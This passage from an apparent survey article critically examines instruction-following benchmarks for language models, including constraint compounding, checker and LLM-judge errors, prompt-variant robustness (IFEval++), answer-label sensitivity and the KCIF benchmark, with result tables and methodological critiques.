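Ren and colleagues filter out rules that make no sense. For example, numerical comparisons apply only to counts, so the benchmark never asks for a sentence that is "greater than 5". A language model and then human experts reviewed the wording of the 2,475 instructions, about half of which are in English and half in Chinese. Unlike COLLIE's method, this one can't guarantee that a natural response exists. But it can use values that don't occur in a collection of texts, and it can make a constraint harder by nesting one part of a response inside another.

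OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 70.2% under strict scoring, but only 49.8% on the instructions graded hard. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, scored 27.8%. Both o3 and DeepSeek-R1 generally lost more accuracy when rules were nested more deeply than when prompts contained more rules. Ren and colleagues conclude that logical depth is the main bottleneck. But deeper rules also need longer and more awkward sentences, so some of the loss may come from misunderstanding the instruction and some from failing to carry it out.

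o3 also scores 13 points higher on the benchmark in Chinese than in English. Ren and colleagues interpret this as a difference between languages, but they built the two sets independently instead of translating one into the other, so the English instructions may have been harder.

### What happens as constraints are added

Suppose a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, and meeting one makes it neither more nor less likely to meet another. The probability that it meets all *k* constraints is then *p*^*k*:

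| Success on each constraint | 3 constraints | 5 constraints | 10 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

If a model meets each constraint 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will meet all the constraints in about 60% of prompts that have ten. A steep fall in the prompt-level score as constraints are added is therefore not evidence that combining constraints is especially hard for models.

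The most detailed measurements come from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026). Its benchmark has 36 types of constraint and puts one to 12 of them in each prompt. In one prompt with four constraints, the model must write a short essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word over eight characters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

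That example also shows how easily a designer can create an impossible prompt, since nobody can write about renewable energy at length under those limits without strain. Vasileva's software rejects contradictory combinations, which make up about 32% of candidates with four constraints and about 98% with 12. It draws parameters from the same ranges throughout and shuffles the order of the constraints. The average difficulty of the constraints, measured one at a time, did not vary significantly with their number.

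For five of the 15 models, the table gives the share of individual constraints each model met and the number of constraints at which its success rate on the whole prompt first fell below 50%.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Whole prompt below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
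| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

Across all 15 models, the share of prompts with every constraint met fell from 70.7% with one constraint to 5.7% with eight and 1.4% with 12. The curve fitted to these results is almost exactly *e*^(−0.376*k*) for *k* constraints, so success falls by about 31% with each added constraint. Vasileva explains the decline as the result of multiplying many probabilities below one. This explanation fits the results much better than Vasileva's name for the decline, "phase transition", a physics term for an abrupt change such as freezing. The curve has no abrupt change, and the 50% line is an arbitrary place to mark one.

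Failures on different constraints are only approximately independent. When prompts had six constraints, GPT-5.5 met 85.8% of the individual constraints. If failures were independent, it would have met all six on 0.858^6, or 40%, of prompts. It did so on at least half, so its failures must have clustered in certain prompts. Vasileva found only a weak correlation between failures on most pairs of constraints, 0.067 on average, but some pairs depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences will also break a constraint that the initial letters of its sentences spell a given word.

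Vasileva also compares the results with a prediction that assumes models meet each constraint independently, and reports that models score 26 points above it even with a single constraint. A single constraint has no others to interact with, so the gap must come from how the prediction was calculated. The prediction appears to use pass rates averaged over prompts with any number of constraints, which are much lower than the rates for prompts with one.

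Success on each individual constraint also fell, from 98.4% to 53.0% for GPT-5.5, which multiplication doesn't explain. The limit on output length may be part of the reason for some models. Most models had 4,096 tokens for both reasoning and answer. Raising Claude 4.7 Opus's limit to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth place to second, and a larger limit moved DeepSeek V4 Pro's 50% point from three constraints to five. A model can therefore fail because it runs out of tokens, even if it understood the constraints.

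Xu and colleagues found no such fall in success on individual constraints. They took constraints from IFBench and put one to three of them into conversations with four to ten user turns, where every constraint still applied to the final response. On average, models met all the constraints in 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three, but the share of individual constraints they met stayed between 33.4% and 40.1%. The way tasks were selected may have helped keep the second share level. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, which would tend to remove hard constraints more often from tasks that contain several.

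The conversations also test whether models forget earlier constraints. Models met constraints from the opening turn as often as those stated just before the final response, and longer conversations made no detectable difference, so forgetting can't explain the failures over four to ten turns. Reasoning raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5 27B completed from 22.3% to 37.6%.

Vasileva tried three remedies, each on three models. Telling the model to plan first had no consistent effect. Having it check and revise its response, or giving it five attempts, moved the 50% point by at most one or two constraints. Five attempts produced only about two-fifths of the improvement expected from independent attempts, because models tended to fail on the same prompts each time.

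Models avoided a forbidden word 89.7% of the time and digits 83.4% of the time, but only 28.4% of their responses repeated no words. Vasileva attributes the difference to the sustained attention that some constraints need. Another possible reason is that most short texts contain neither a particular forbidden word nor any digits, so a model could often pass even if it ignored the constraint.

The same problem affects Vasileva's evidence that models understand constraints they fail to meet. Responses to the instruction to use every word just once earned an average of 78.6% partial credit, but an ordinary short text already consists largely of words that occur once. A response of 48 words to a request for exactly 50 is better evidence, because few models would come that close by accident.

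Vasileva also included 444 impossible prompts, such as one that bans the letter "e" but requires the word "telephone". When a required word contained a banned letter, models included the word at least 73% of the time and respected the ban at most 7% of the time. A designer who creates such a conflict by mistake would see many failures on letter bans and few on required words, and might wrongly conclude that the bans are harder to follow.

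### When the checker gives the wrong verdict

A checker's verdict is repeatable but can be consistently wrong. Vasileva audited an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 30 types of constraint, and found 5,733 discrepancies among 55,962 reported failures (10.2%).

Almost two-thirds of these, 3,721, came from notes that models added to their responses. For example, a model would write an essay without the letter "j" and then add "Note: I avoided the letter 'j'", which contains the letter. Such notes caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on banned letters. It is debatable whether the checker was wrong, because the instruction bans the letter from the entire response. The note would be a problem if the user's software processed the full response, but not if the user wanted only the essay.

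Other discrepancies are clearer errors:

- Models put the first letter of each sentence in bold to show that the letters spelled the required word. The checker read the asterisks as the first characters and failed them.
- Of 189 logic puzzles, 106 had more than one valid solution, but the checker accepted only one.
- Told to number a list without using digits, models wrote "one", "two" and so on. The checker could find list items only by their digits.

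Vasileva's main remedy was to ask models to put the final answer between special tags and have the checker score only the text inside them. This would have resolved about 80% of the discrepancies, but it also gave models another instruction to follow. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of responses and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. Without tags, the checker scored the full response, including any reasoning, and often marked every constraint as failed. Missing tags therefore explain part of these two models' low scores.

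A second audit, of the version with 36 types, examined samples of responses that had nearly passed. It found that some models quoted the instruction about tags before answering, so the software extracted the quotation instead of the answer in more than 7,500 results. Another error affected logic puzzles that required the solution in a structured data format. Correcting it would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on these puzzles from 15% to 59%. Vasileva corrected both errors before the final analysis. A remaining fault in reading ordered lists accounted for about 27% of the sampled failures on the ordered-list constraint.

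Checker errors compound across constraints, as model errors do. If each checker independently rejects 2% of correct responses, a perfect model will pass only 0.98^10, or about 82%, of prompts with ten constraints. Adding constraints to make a benchmark harder therefore also makes its scores more sensitive to faulty checkers.

A checker can also be too lenient. In 82.4% of the responses that passed a requirement for a certain number of code blocks, the blocks were empty. Another instruction required seven sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted its sentences and counted the words, but failed because it was off by one word in two places. Llama 3.1 405B passed by repeating its first three sentences in reverse order at the end. The instruction allows this, but someone comparing the scores would conclude that Llama had better control over sentence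 length.

No response passed every constraint on any of the impossible prompts, and Vasileva concludes that the checkers are "airtight". The result shows that the checkers did not pass both sides of a contradiction. But this test can't detect correct responses that the checkers failed, which made up most of the errors in the audits.

Ren and colleagues compared their checker with human experts on 500 responses and found 97% agreement. The 3% disagreement is about the same size as o3's lead over the next-best model, o4-mini, which scored 67.3%. Checker errors could change the ranking if they affected some models more than others, and Vasileva's audit shows that they can fall mainly on models with a particular habit, such as adding notes.

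### Requirements that need a judge

No simple program can tell whether a response keeps a friendly tone or stays in the role of a tour guide. For such requirements, researchers usually ask a language model to act as judge. Xu and colleagues used both methods, with 1,245 tasks checked by programs and 1,471 scored mainly by judges against lists of yes-or-no criteria:

| | Program-checked tasks | Judge-scored tasks |
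|---|---|---|
| Constraints or criteria per task | 1–3 | 1–20 (median 6) |
| Individual requirements met, average of 14 models | 37.5% | 90.6% |
| Best score on whole tasks | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The programs and the judges score different requirements, so the gap between 37.5% and 90.6% doesn't prove that judges are lenient. The programs check requirements such as a keyword at an exact position, which are hard for models however anyone scores them, while the judges mostly assess tone, scope and persona, which instruction-tuned models handle well.

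Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on the judge-scored tasks, but the choice of tasks may have given it an advantage. It wrote the tasks and their criteria, and Xu and colleagues kept a task only if the model had produced at least one response that met every criterion. It was also one of the three judges, but favoritism by one judge is unlikely to explain the result, because all three ranked the 14 models in almost the same order.

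Changing the judge affected the models' scores more than their ranking. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B score the same responses. A model's score on whole tasks varied by 7.1 points on average depending on the judge, while only 23.5 points separated the best model from the worst. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 12 of the models their highest score, and GPT-5.5 gave 13 their lowest. Scores from different judges therefore can't be compared.

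Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94–96% of criteria. This is weak evidence of reliability, as with the human judges in the Turking Test, here because the judges accepted about 90% of criteria and would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.53 and 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the judges often disagreed about which responses had failed.

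Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so checking whether they are right requires human labels. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests how accurately judges rank several responses to the same instruction by how well each follows it. Developers need such rankings when they use judges to train models. *IF-RewardBench* has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses, while the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, an earlier test of judges, has 160 instructions. Wen and colleagues report "significant deficiencies" in current judges.

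*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares judges and programs on the same responses. Su and colleagues labelled 820 responses to instructions that mixed tone and topic with countable requirements such as length. A plain GPT-4.1 judge accepted 347 of the 429 responses that broke an instruction and rejected only two of the 391 that complied. GPT-4.1 tended to estimate the number of words instead of counting them. Su and colleagues made the faulty responses by altering the instructions that went with good ones, so many looked right apart from a detail. A judge would probably make fewer errors on responses with more obvious faults.

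GPT-4.1 then split each instruction into separate constraints and wrote a short program for every constraint that code could check, leaving only tone and topic to a judge. This reduced the wrongly accepted responses from 347 to 23. Splitting the instruction without writing programs left 81, so both steps helped. But the method depends on a capable model. GPT-4o-mini did worse with it than as a plain judge, partly because it tried to check topics with code, writing programs that accepted a text as being about education if it contained the word "education".

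## 2023–2026: Changing the wording and the answer labels

Even a flawless checker tests only the responses to the prompts a designer wrote. A model that succeeds with "List all the nouns in this sentence:" might fail with "Which words here are nouns?", or when a dash replaces the colon. To measure the effect of such changes, researchers keep the source texts and correct answers but change other parts of the prompt.

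In early work from 2024, Sclar and colleagues varied spacing, separators and other formatting, while Mizrahi and colleagues called for testing models on many paraphrases of each instruction. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites both papers as evidence that models can be highly sensitive to the form of a prompt. Changing the layout is the cleaner test, because replacing a colon with a dash doesn't change what the instruction means, whereas a paraphrase can change the meaning slightly, and then a different response may be correct.

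### Ten versions of each IFEval prompt

By 2025, GPT-5 met every constraint in 95.9% of IFEval prompts. Dong and colleagues asked whether a model this good would still succeed when users made nearly the same request in different words.

They began with 48 IFEval prompts that limit the number of words in the response, and had GPT-5-mini turn each into a template with two blanks, one for the relation ("at least", "at most" or "around") and one for the number. Filling in every multiple of ten from 50 to 800 gave 76 values and 3 × 76 × 48 = 10,944 prompts, which they gave to Qwen3-8B. Its success depended heavily on the exact number, especially with "around". Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" words could make many responses fail.

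Any text under 600 words is also under 610, so these failures can't come from a harder requirement. But Qwen3-8B writes a new text for each prompt. If its responses tend to end near the limit, any trivial change to the prompt could push some of them over, and the number itself may matter less than it seems.

For the full benchmark, IFEval++, a language model wrote nine cousin prompts for each of the 541 originals, three by each of three methods. One original asks for a blog post about sleeping well:

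| Version | Request | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | at least 400 words | at least 400 words |
| Rephrasing | the same in other words | at least 400 words |
| Distractor | at least 400 words, with a single blank line between paragraphs | at least 400 words |
| Reconfiguration | around 450 words | around 450 words |

Some constraints, such as a requirement to respond in JSON (a structured data format), have no value to change. For these, the reconfigured prompt changes the task but keeps the required format.

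A model that writes cousin prompts can drop a constraint or add a contradictory one. Dong and colleagues therefore used GPT-5-mini as a validity checker. It received each prompt together with the code for scoring the response and flagged anything that might be wrong. They refined its instructions on 900 prompts with planted errors, of which it caught 898. It also caught 2,997 of 3,000 further faulty prompts. Planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones, but many of the original IFEval prompts that the checker flagged were also flawed or ambiguous. Dong and colleagues corrected these before testing the models.

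Their measure, reliable@*k*, gives a case one point if the model passes all *k* versions and nothing otherwise. The score is the average over cases, so reliable@1 is ordinary accuracy on the originals. Two models that each pass 90% of all prompts can have very different reliable@10 scores. A model that passes all ten versions of 90% of the cases and fails every version of the rest scores 90%, while a model that fails exactly one version of every case scores zero.

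Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. The table shows four of them. In each of the three middle columns, a model gets credit only if it succeeds on the original and on all three cousins of one type.

| Model | Original | With rephrasings | With distractors | With reconfigurations | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 77.8% | 73.4% | 70.2% | 61.6% |
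| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop of any model, losing 17.5 points, or 18.3% of its original score. Qwen3-0.6B had the largest, at 61.8%. Gemma-3-27B ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval but seventh on all ten versions.

### Where GPT-5's failures fall

If GPT-5 failed each version independently 4.1% of the time, it would pass all ten versions of about 66% of cases (0.959^10). It passed all ten for 78.4%, so its failures seem to cluster in certain cases. The clustering is much stronger in weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo would have scored below 1% if its failures were independent, but it scored 27.9%. A model that fails one version of a case is probably more likely to fail the others because some cases are harder, perhaps because they contain a difficult constraint.

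The 66% is only a rough benchmark because it assumes that GPT-5 passes cousin prompts as often as originals. If the cousins are harder on average, independent failures would give a lower figure, and the clustering would be stronger than it looks. A bug in a checker could also produce clustering by rejecting good responses to several versions of the same case.

Among the cases where GPT-5 passed the original, it also passed all three rephrasings 94% of the time, all three distractor versions 90% of the time and all three reconfigurations 92% of the time. If the three types of change had caused failures independently, it would have passed all ten versions in about 75% of cases. That is close to the actual 78.4%, so the different types of change mostly caused failures in different cases. Rephrasings alone would have exposed fewer than a third of the cases where GPT-5 passed the original but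 failed another version.

Dong and colleagues point out that a rephrasing changes how the model has to understand the instruction but leaves the required response the same. A distractor or a new word limit also changes what the model has to do. GPT-5's 5.5-point drop on rephrasings is therefore the best estimate of how much wording alone lowered its score, though it may be too high. Each prompt received only one response, so we don't know how often GPT-5 would fail if it were given the original prompt several times. Greedy decoding, the default in these experiments, leaves little chance variation, but a harmless change of wording can still push a long response over a limit.

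GPT-5's average success rate may also have fallen by less than the drop to 78.4% suggests. It passed the original but failed at least one cousin in about 95 of the 541 cases. If each of those cases contained a single failure, GPT-5 would have failed only about 2% of the 4,869 cousin prompts. A user who sends one request cares mostly about the average, while a company that runs many variants of the same request may care more about reliable@10.

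Unfamiliar wording, at least as measured by perplexity, explained very little about which prompts Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B failed. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Dong and colleagues used it to try to distinguish 600 prompts that Qwen3-8B had followed from 600 that it had not, and did the same for Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, perplexity scored 0.497 for Qwen3-8B and 0.529 for Qwen2.5-7B. The models' own stated confidence was also close to guessing, at 0.549 and 0.518.

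The models could usually produce a compliant response if they had more attempts. When a prompt counted as passed if any of three attempts passed, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both beat the single-attempt score of Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model at 71.0%. The gains levelled off at around 12 attempts. The improvement suggests that the failures don't come from a lack of skill, but users can benefit only if they have a checker to pick out the compliant response. More reasoning also usually helped, particularly for GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B worse.

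Dong and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on additional cousins of the IFEval prompts. Its reliable@10 rose steadily and passed 45% after 200 training steps, whereas training on Alpaca's general instructions slightly lowered it. But they removed only exact matches with the test prompts, so the training data still included prompts closely related to the test, and the gain may not extend to other instructions.

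### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

*The Atomic Instruction Gap* keeps the questions and options of multiple-choice datasets the same but labels the options with numbers, letters or Roman numerals. The instruction changes to match the labels, for instance "Respond with only the letter." The questions come from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects with four options per question, and the harder MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten. Scoring is by exact match.

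The table gives averages for 20 instruction-tuned open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The last column shows the share of responses that consisted of a permitted label, whether or not it was correct.

| Option labels | MMLU accuracy | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Permitted labels on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 63.06% | 35.50% | 98.81% |
| Letters | 42.16% | 22.33% | 51.22% |
| Roman numerals | 32.62% | 20.17% | 44.12% |

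With Roman numeral labels, 10 of the 20 models scored below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* concludes that instruction-tuned models "fundamentally fail to execute atomic instructions", meaning simple, one-part instructions. But models could also lose points because they struggle to connect an unusual label to its option, or because exact-match scoring rejects good answers in the wrong form.

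Results for four models on MMLU-Pro suggest that connecting labels to options is not the main difficulty. If it were, the models would give permitted labels but often the wrong ones. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers that used a permitted label.

| Model | Numbers | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 32B | 44.9% / 99.6% | 43.7% / 96.3% | 42.1% / 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.0% / 99.9% | 40.8% / 84.7% | 39.5% / 99.3% |
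| Qwen2.5 3B | 31.6% / 100.0% | 3.9% / 7.1% | 8.9% / 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% / 99.8% | 8.4% / 15.0% | 2.8% / 9.3% |

OLMo-2 32B and Qwen2.5 7B almost always gave a permitted Roman numeral, and their accuracy was only 1.5 to 3 points lower than with numbers, so connecting labels to options can't have been very hard for them. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B did badly because they rarely gave a permitted label. When they did give a letter, it was correct more than half the time, which was better than their accuracy with numbers. But they may have given letters mostly on easy questions, so they didn't necessarily know the other answers.

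These models mostly wrote a number instead. When the instruction asked for a letter, 97% of Qwen2.5 3B's responses were either a permitted letter or a number, so about 90% were numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 76% were numbers. Rejecting these responses under exact match was correct, because the instruction explicitly asked for a letter. But "2" could still stand for the second option, and scoring the numbers by position would show whether the models had picked the right option and given it the wrong label.

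The two Phi-3 models scored about 64% on MMLU with numbers and practically zero with letters. On MMLU-Pro, almost none of their responses to the letter prompts were just a letter or a number, but some may have been a correct letter followed by an explanation. More lenient answer extraction might raise their letter scores. It could not remove the overall effect, because the MMLU averages for the other 18 models are still 63% with numbers, 47% with letters and 36% with Roman numerals.

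Three worked examples in the prompt did not significantly improve average accuracy on MMLU-Pro with any type of label, but results for individual models changed greatly in both directions. The share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that were permitted letters rose from 15% to 79%, and its accuracy with letters rose by 27 points to about 35%, not far below its score with numbers. With examples of how to answer in letters, the model could evidently answer many of the questions it had previously got wrong. For Qwen2.5 14B, however, the share of permitted letters fell from 97% to 80%.

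Removing the written instruction lowered average MMLU accuracy by 1.9 points with numbers and 10.8 with Roman numerals, so the instruction had partly overcome the models' preference for other labels. This preference seems to come partly from pretraining. Instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons with base models but narrowed the gap between label types in only five.

The exact sizes of these effects may not be reliable. All the models ran at reduced numerical precision to save memory, without a comparison at full precision, and those with 70 billion or more parameters were tested on only 5% of the questions. At least one published score must also be wrong. Llama 3.3 70B reportedly answered 53% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly with Roman numerals but gave a permitted numeral only 16.5% of the time, which is impossible under exact-match scoring because every correct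 answer must be a permitted numeral. Still, the main result is a real failure to follow instructions, since several models kept writing numbers when told to write letters. It does not show that they cannot carry out simple instructions in general, or that they knew less.

### Easy questions that models must get right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines changes to a prompt with repeated attempts at it, a combination IFEval++ lacks. The Google DeepMind benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Each family has a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's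 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The main score, family pass^4, credits a family only if the model solves all four of its questions consistently across repeated attempts. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average family pass^4 was 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%. All five scored 100% when only one of four attempts had to succeed, so they could answer the questions, but not on every attempt.

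As with IFEval++, scores fall partly because a model must get more responses right to pass. A family of four questions, with four correct answers required for each, takes 16 correct responses. A model with a 97% success rate on each response and independent errors would pass only 61% of families (0.97^16). The actual average of 85.8% suggests that errors cluster here too, with models nearly always getting many families right and repeatedly making errors on a few. Smaller models were far less consistent. Among 12 selected models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest family pass^4 was 18.6%, though every model scored at least 98.5% when only one of four attempts had to succeed.

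These percentages don't apply to easy questions in general, and models would score higher on a random sample of them. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. This selection makes the benchmark good at finding weaknesses.

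The overall score also depends heavily on visual perception, so it is not mainly a measure of instruction following. Of the 544 questions, 316 include an image, and visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The category closest to the tasks in earlier sections, with bans and formatting rules that go against a model's usual output, has 13 families and 52 questions. A model could understand every instruction and still lose most of its points by misjudging positions in pictures. Kelly and colleagues found that additional reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols, which also suggests that the difficulty was in seeing the images rather than understanding the questions.

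### What to vary and what to report

A designer learns most by keeping the source texts fixed and making one type of change at a time:

| Change | What should stay the same | Likely causes of a lower or unstable score |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeat the prompt) | everything | chance in producing the response |
| Layout | the words and the correct answer | dependence on a particular format |
| Paraphrase | the correct answer | misunderstanding, or a shift in meaning |
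| Distractor instruction | the constraint being scored | the extra work, or a hidden conflict |
| Parameter value | the type of constraint | weak skill at certain values |
| Answer labels | the options and their order | a habit of using other labels, or trouble connecting labels to options |

The repeated prompt is the baseline for all the other rows. If a model passes ten identical prompts in 85% of cases and ten paraphrases in 80%, the wording accounts for only about five points. Without the repeats, a reader could easily attribute the entire 20% failure rate to wording. The repeats need the same decoding settings as the paraphrases.

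A graph of success at each parameter value is better than one average, which could hide a difference in success between "at most 600" and "at most 610". For answer labels, a designer should publish both the accuracy and the share of responses that use a permitted label, and keep the raw responses so that other researchers can rescore them.

The average over all versions and the share of cases with every version correct measure different things, so a report needs both. It also needs to give the number of versions and attempts behind the second figure, which can fall but not rise as these increase. GPT-5, for example, has a reliable@4 of 90% and a reliable@10 of 78%.

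Ten versions of each of 541 prompts provide less evidence than 5,410 unrelated prompts, because a model that fails one version is more likely to fail another. Treating the versions as unrelated makes the score look more certain than it is. Rojas describes a better method for Humanity's First Exam, which draws 10,000 random samples of whole families of related prompts, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score for each sample. The spread of these scores shows how much the result depends on which families the benchmark contains.

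## 2024–2026: Adding instructions to knowledge and mathematics questions

A program that checks whether a response stays within a word limit or avoids commas does not check whether the answer is correct. If a designer adds such an instruction to a question with a known answer, the same response can be used to test both whether the model answered correctly and whether it followed the instruction.

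The added instruction can change the correct output, so that the model has to write 1251 when the answer is 1250. It can also restrict only the text around the answer, for instance by banning commas from the solution.

### One question under several instructions

Murthy and colleagues built KCIF, first posted in 2024, from five multiple-choice datasets. MMLU-Pro has exam questions in 14 subjects, and MathQA has mathematical word problems. BoolQ has true-or-false questions about a passage, PIQA has choices between two ways of doing a practical task, and Winogrande has sentences with a blank to fill. They planned to use 1,500 questions from each dataset, but the published counts work out to 2,100 for MMLU-Pro and 1,267 for Winogrande.

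KCIF has 13 types of instruction. One MathQA question is about a man who walks at 5 km/h and crosses a bridge in 15 minutes. The model must find the length of the bridge in metres, and the options are (a) 600, (b) 750, (c) 1000, (d) 1250 and (e) none of these. Several of the instructions give these outputs:

| Instruction | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Print the label of the correct option | d |
| Print the text of the correct option | 1250 |
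| Print the text in capitals | 1250 |
| Print the text in reverse | 0521 |
| If the answer is a number, add one | 1251 |
| If the answer is a number, use two decimal places | 1250.00 |
| Append "ENDOFRESPONSE" to the text | 1250ENDOFRESPONSE |
| List the wrong options in ascending order | 600, 750, 1000, none of these |

Murthy and colleagues applied the capitals instruction to every question, including those with purely numerical answers. The instruction doesn't change a numerical answer, so a model that ignored it would still pass on those questions.

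Some of the templates are also ambiguous. One tells the model to sort all the options "using their values, in alphabetical order" and join their last characters. In a published example, the options are 124%, 120%, 96%, 90% and 64%, and the expected output is 40604, which comes from sorting by size. Sorting alphabetically gives 04406, so a model that followed the word "alphabetical" literally would be marked wrong. Another template asks for the answer reversed and in alternating upper and lower case. In the published example, the alternation counts spaces but not the full stop at the start, and the instruction doesn't mention either.

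Two computer scientists tried 75 instances by hand and got 98.67% and 94.67% right, so most of the instructions are clear enough for people. But the sample had only about one instance for each pairing of instruction and dataset, so it could easily have missed a fault in a particular template.

### Classifying the errors

For instructions that change the letters, format or value of the answer, Murthy and colleagues divided their precomputed wrong outputs into two sets. One set holds the outputs of a model that didn't carry out the instruction, and the other holds those of a model that chose the wrong option. An output can be in both. If the model must reverse the answer to the bridge question, the classification works like this:

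| Response | What happened | Class of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0521 | right option, reversed | none |
| 1250 | right option, not reversed | instruction following |
| d | right option, but its label | instruction following |
| 0001 | wrong option (1000), reversed | knowledge |
| 1000 | wrong option, not reversed | both |
| 0512 | right option, with a slip in reversing | unclassified |

About 20% of errors fit neither set. The share was much higher for the weakest models. On instructions that manipulate letters, nearly 48% of all responses from Llama-3.2-1B were unclassified errors.

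Murthy and colleagues think unclassified errors are probably the more severe failures to follow instructions. That seems right for a response that never reaches an answer, but not for the last row of the table, where the model solved the question and followed the instruction except for swapping two digits. Some PIQA options are more than thirty words long, and dropping a single letter when reversing the text also makes the whole response an unclassified error.

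### What an added instruction costs

Each prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and then write the final output after "Response:". Each score in the next table is the share of exact matches. The last column gives the average drop in score across all five instruction categories, relative to the score for printing the label.

| Model | Label | Text | Reversing or changing case | Adding one | Sorting and joining all options | Average loss |
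|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 90.5% |

These are all 2024 models, and GPT-4o was evaluated on a smaller version of the test. Its score fell by 36.2%, from 0.81 to about 0.52.

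Asking models to print the text of the answer instead of its label lowered scores by about 20% on average. Most of the drop came from small models, and GPT-4o lost only four points. Some models kept printing labels, which is a clear failure to follow the instruction. Others reasoned but never gave a final answer. Exact match also rejects a response that drops a full stop or corrects a spelling mistake in the option, so some of the loss on long options comes from imperfect copying.

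A model can sort and join all the options without solving the question, so lack of knowledge can't explain why GPT-4o failed this task 37% of the time. The conflict over alphabetical order might explain some of the failures.

### Reversing a string as a test of obedience

Reversing "1250" is easy, but reversing a sentence is harder because tokenization makes it difficult for models to manipulate letters. A model may therefore score low on reversal because it can't reverse the text correctly, even when its output attempts the reversal. The Qwen models' scores fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.62 when it had to add one to a number but only 0.32 when it had to manipulate letters.

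GPT-4o fits this less well, because it scored 0.49 on both even though it can obviously add one to a number. However, the adding instruction applies only to questions from MathQA and MMLU-Pro, while the label score of 0.81 covers all five datasets. If those two datasets are harder than the rest, part of GPT-4o's drop from 0.81 to 0.49 comes from the difficulty of the questions.

To measure the reversal skill by itself, the designer could give the model the correct answer and ask only for the reversal. The designer could also score only the questions that the model answered correctly under the plain instruction, as the Instruction-Following Failure Rate does. KCIF's error classes serve part of the same purpose, but they can't identify cases where the model tried to reverse the text and made mistakes.

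### Instructions that should change nothing

Murthy and colleagues tested distractor instructions, which do not apply to the answer, such as adding one to a numerical answer when the correct answer is a phrase. Compared with a plain instruction to print the answer's text, these instructions lowered scores by 5–10% for Llama models, 20–30% for Phi and Qwen models, and 10–15% for the frontier group, which included GPT-4o.

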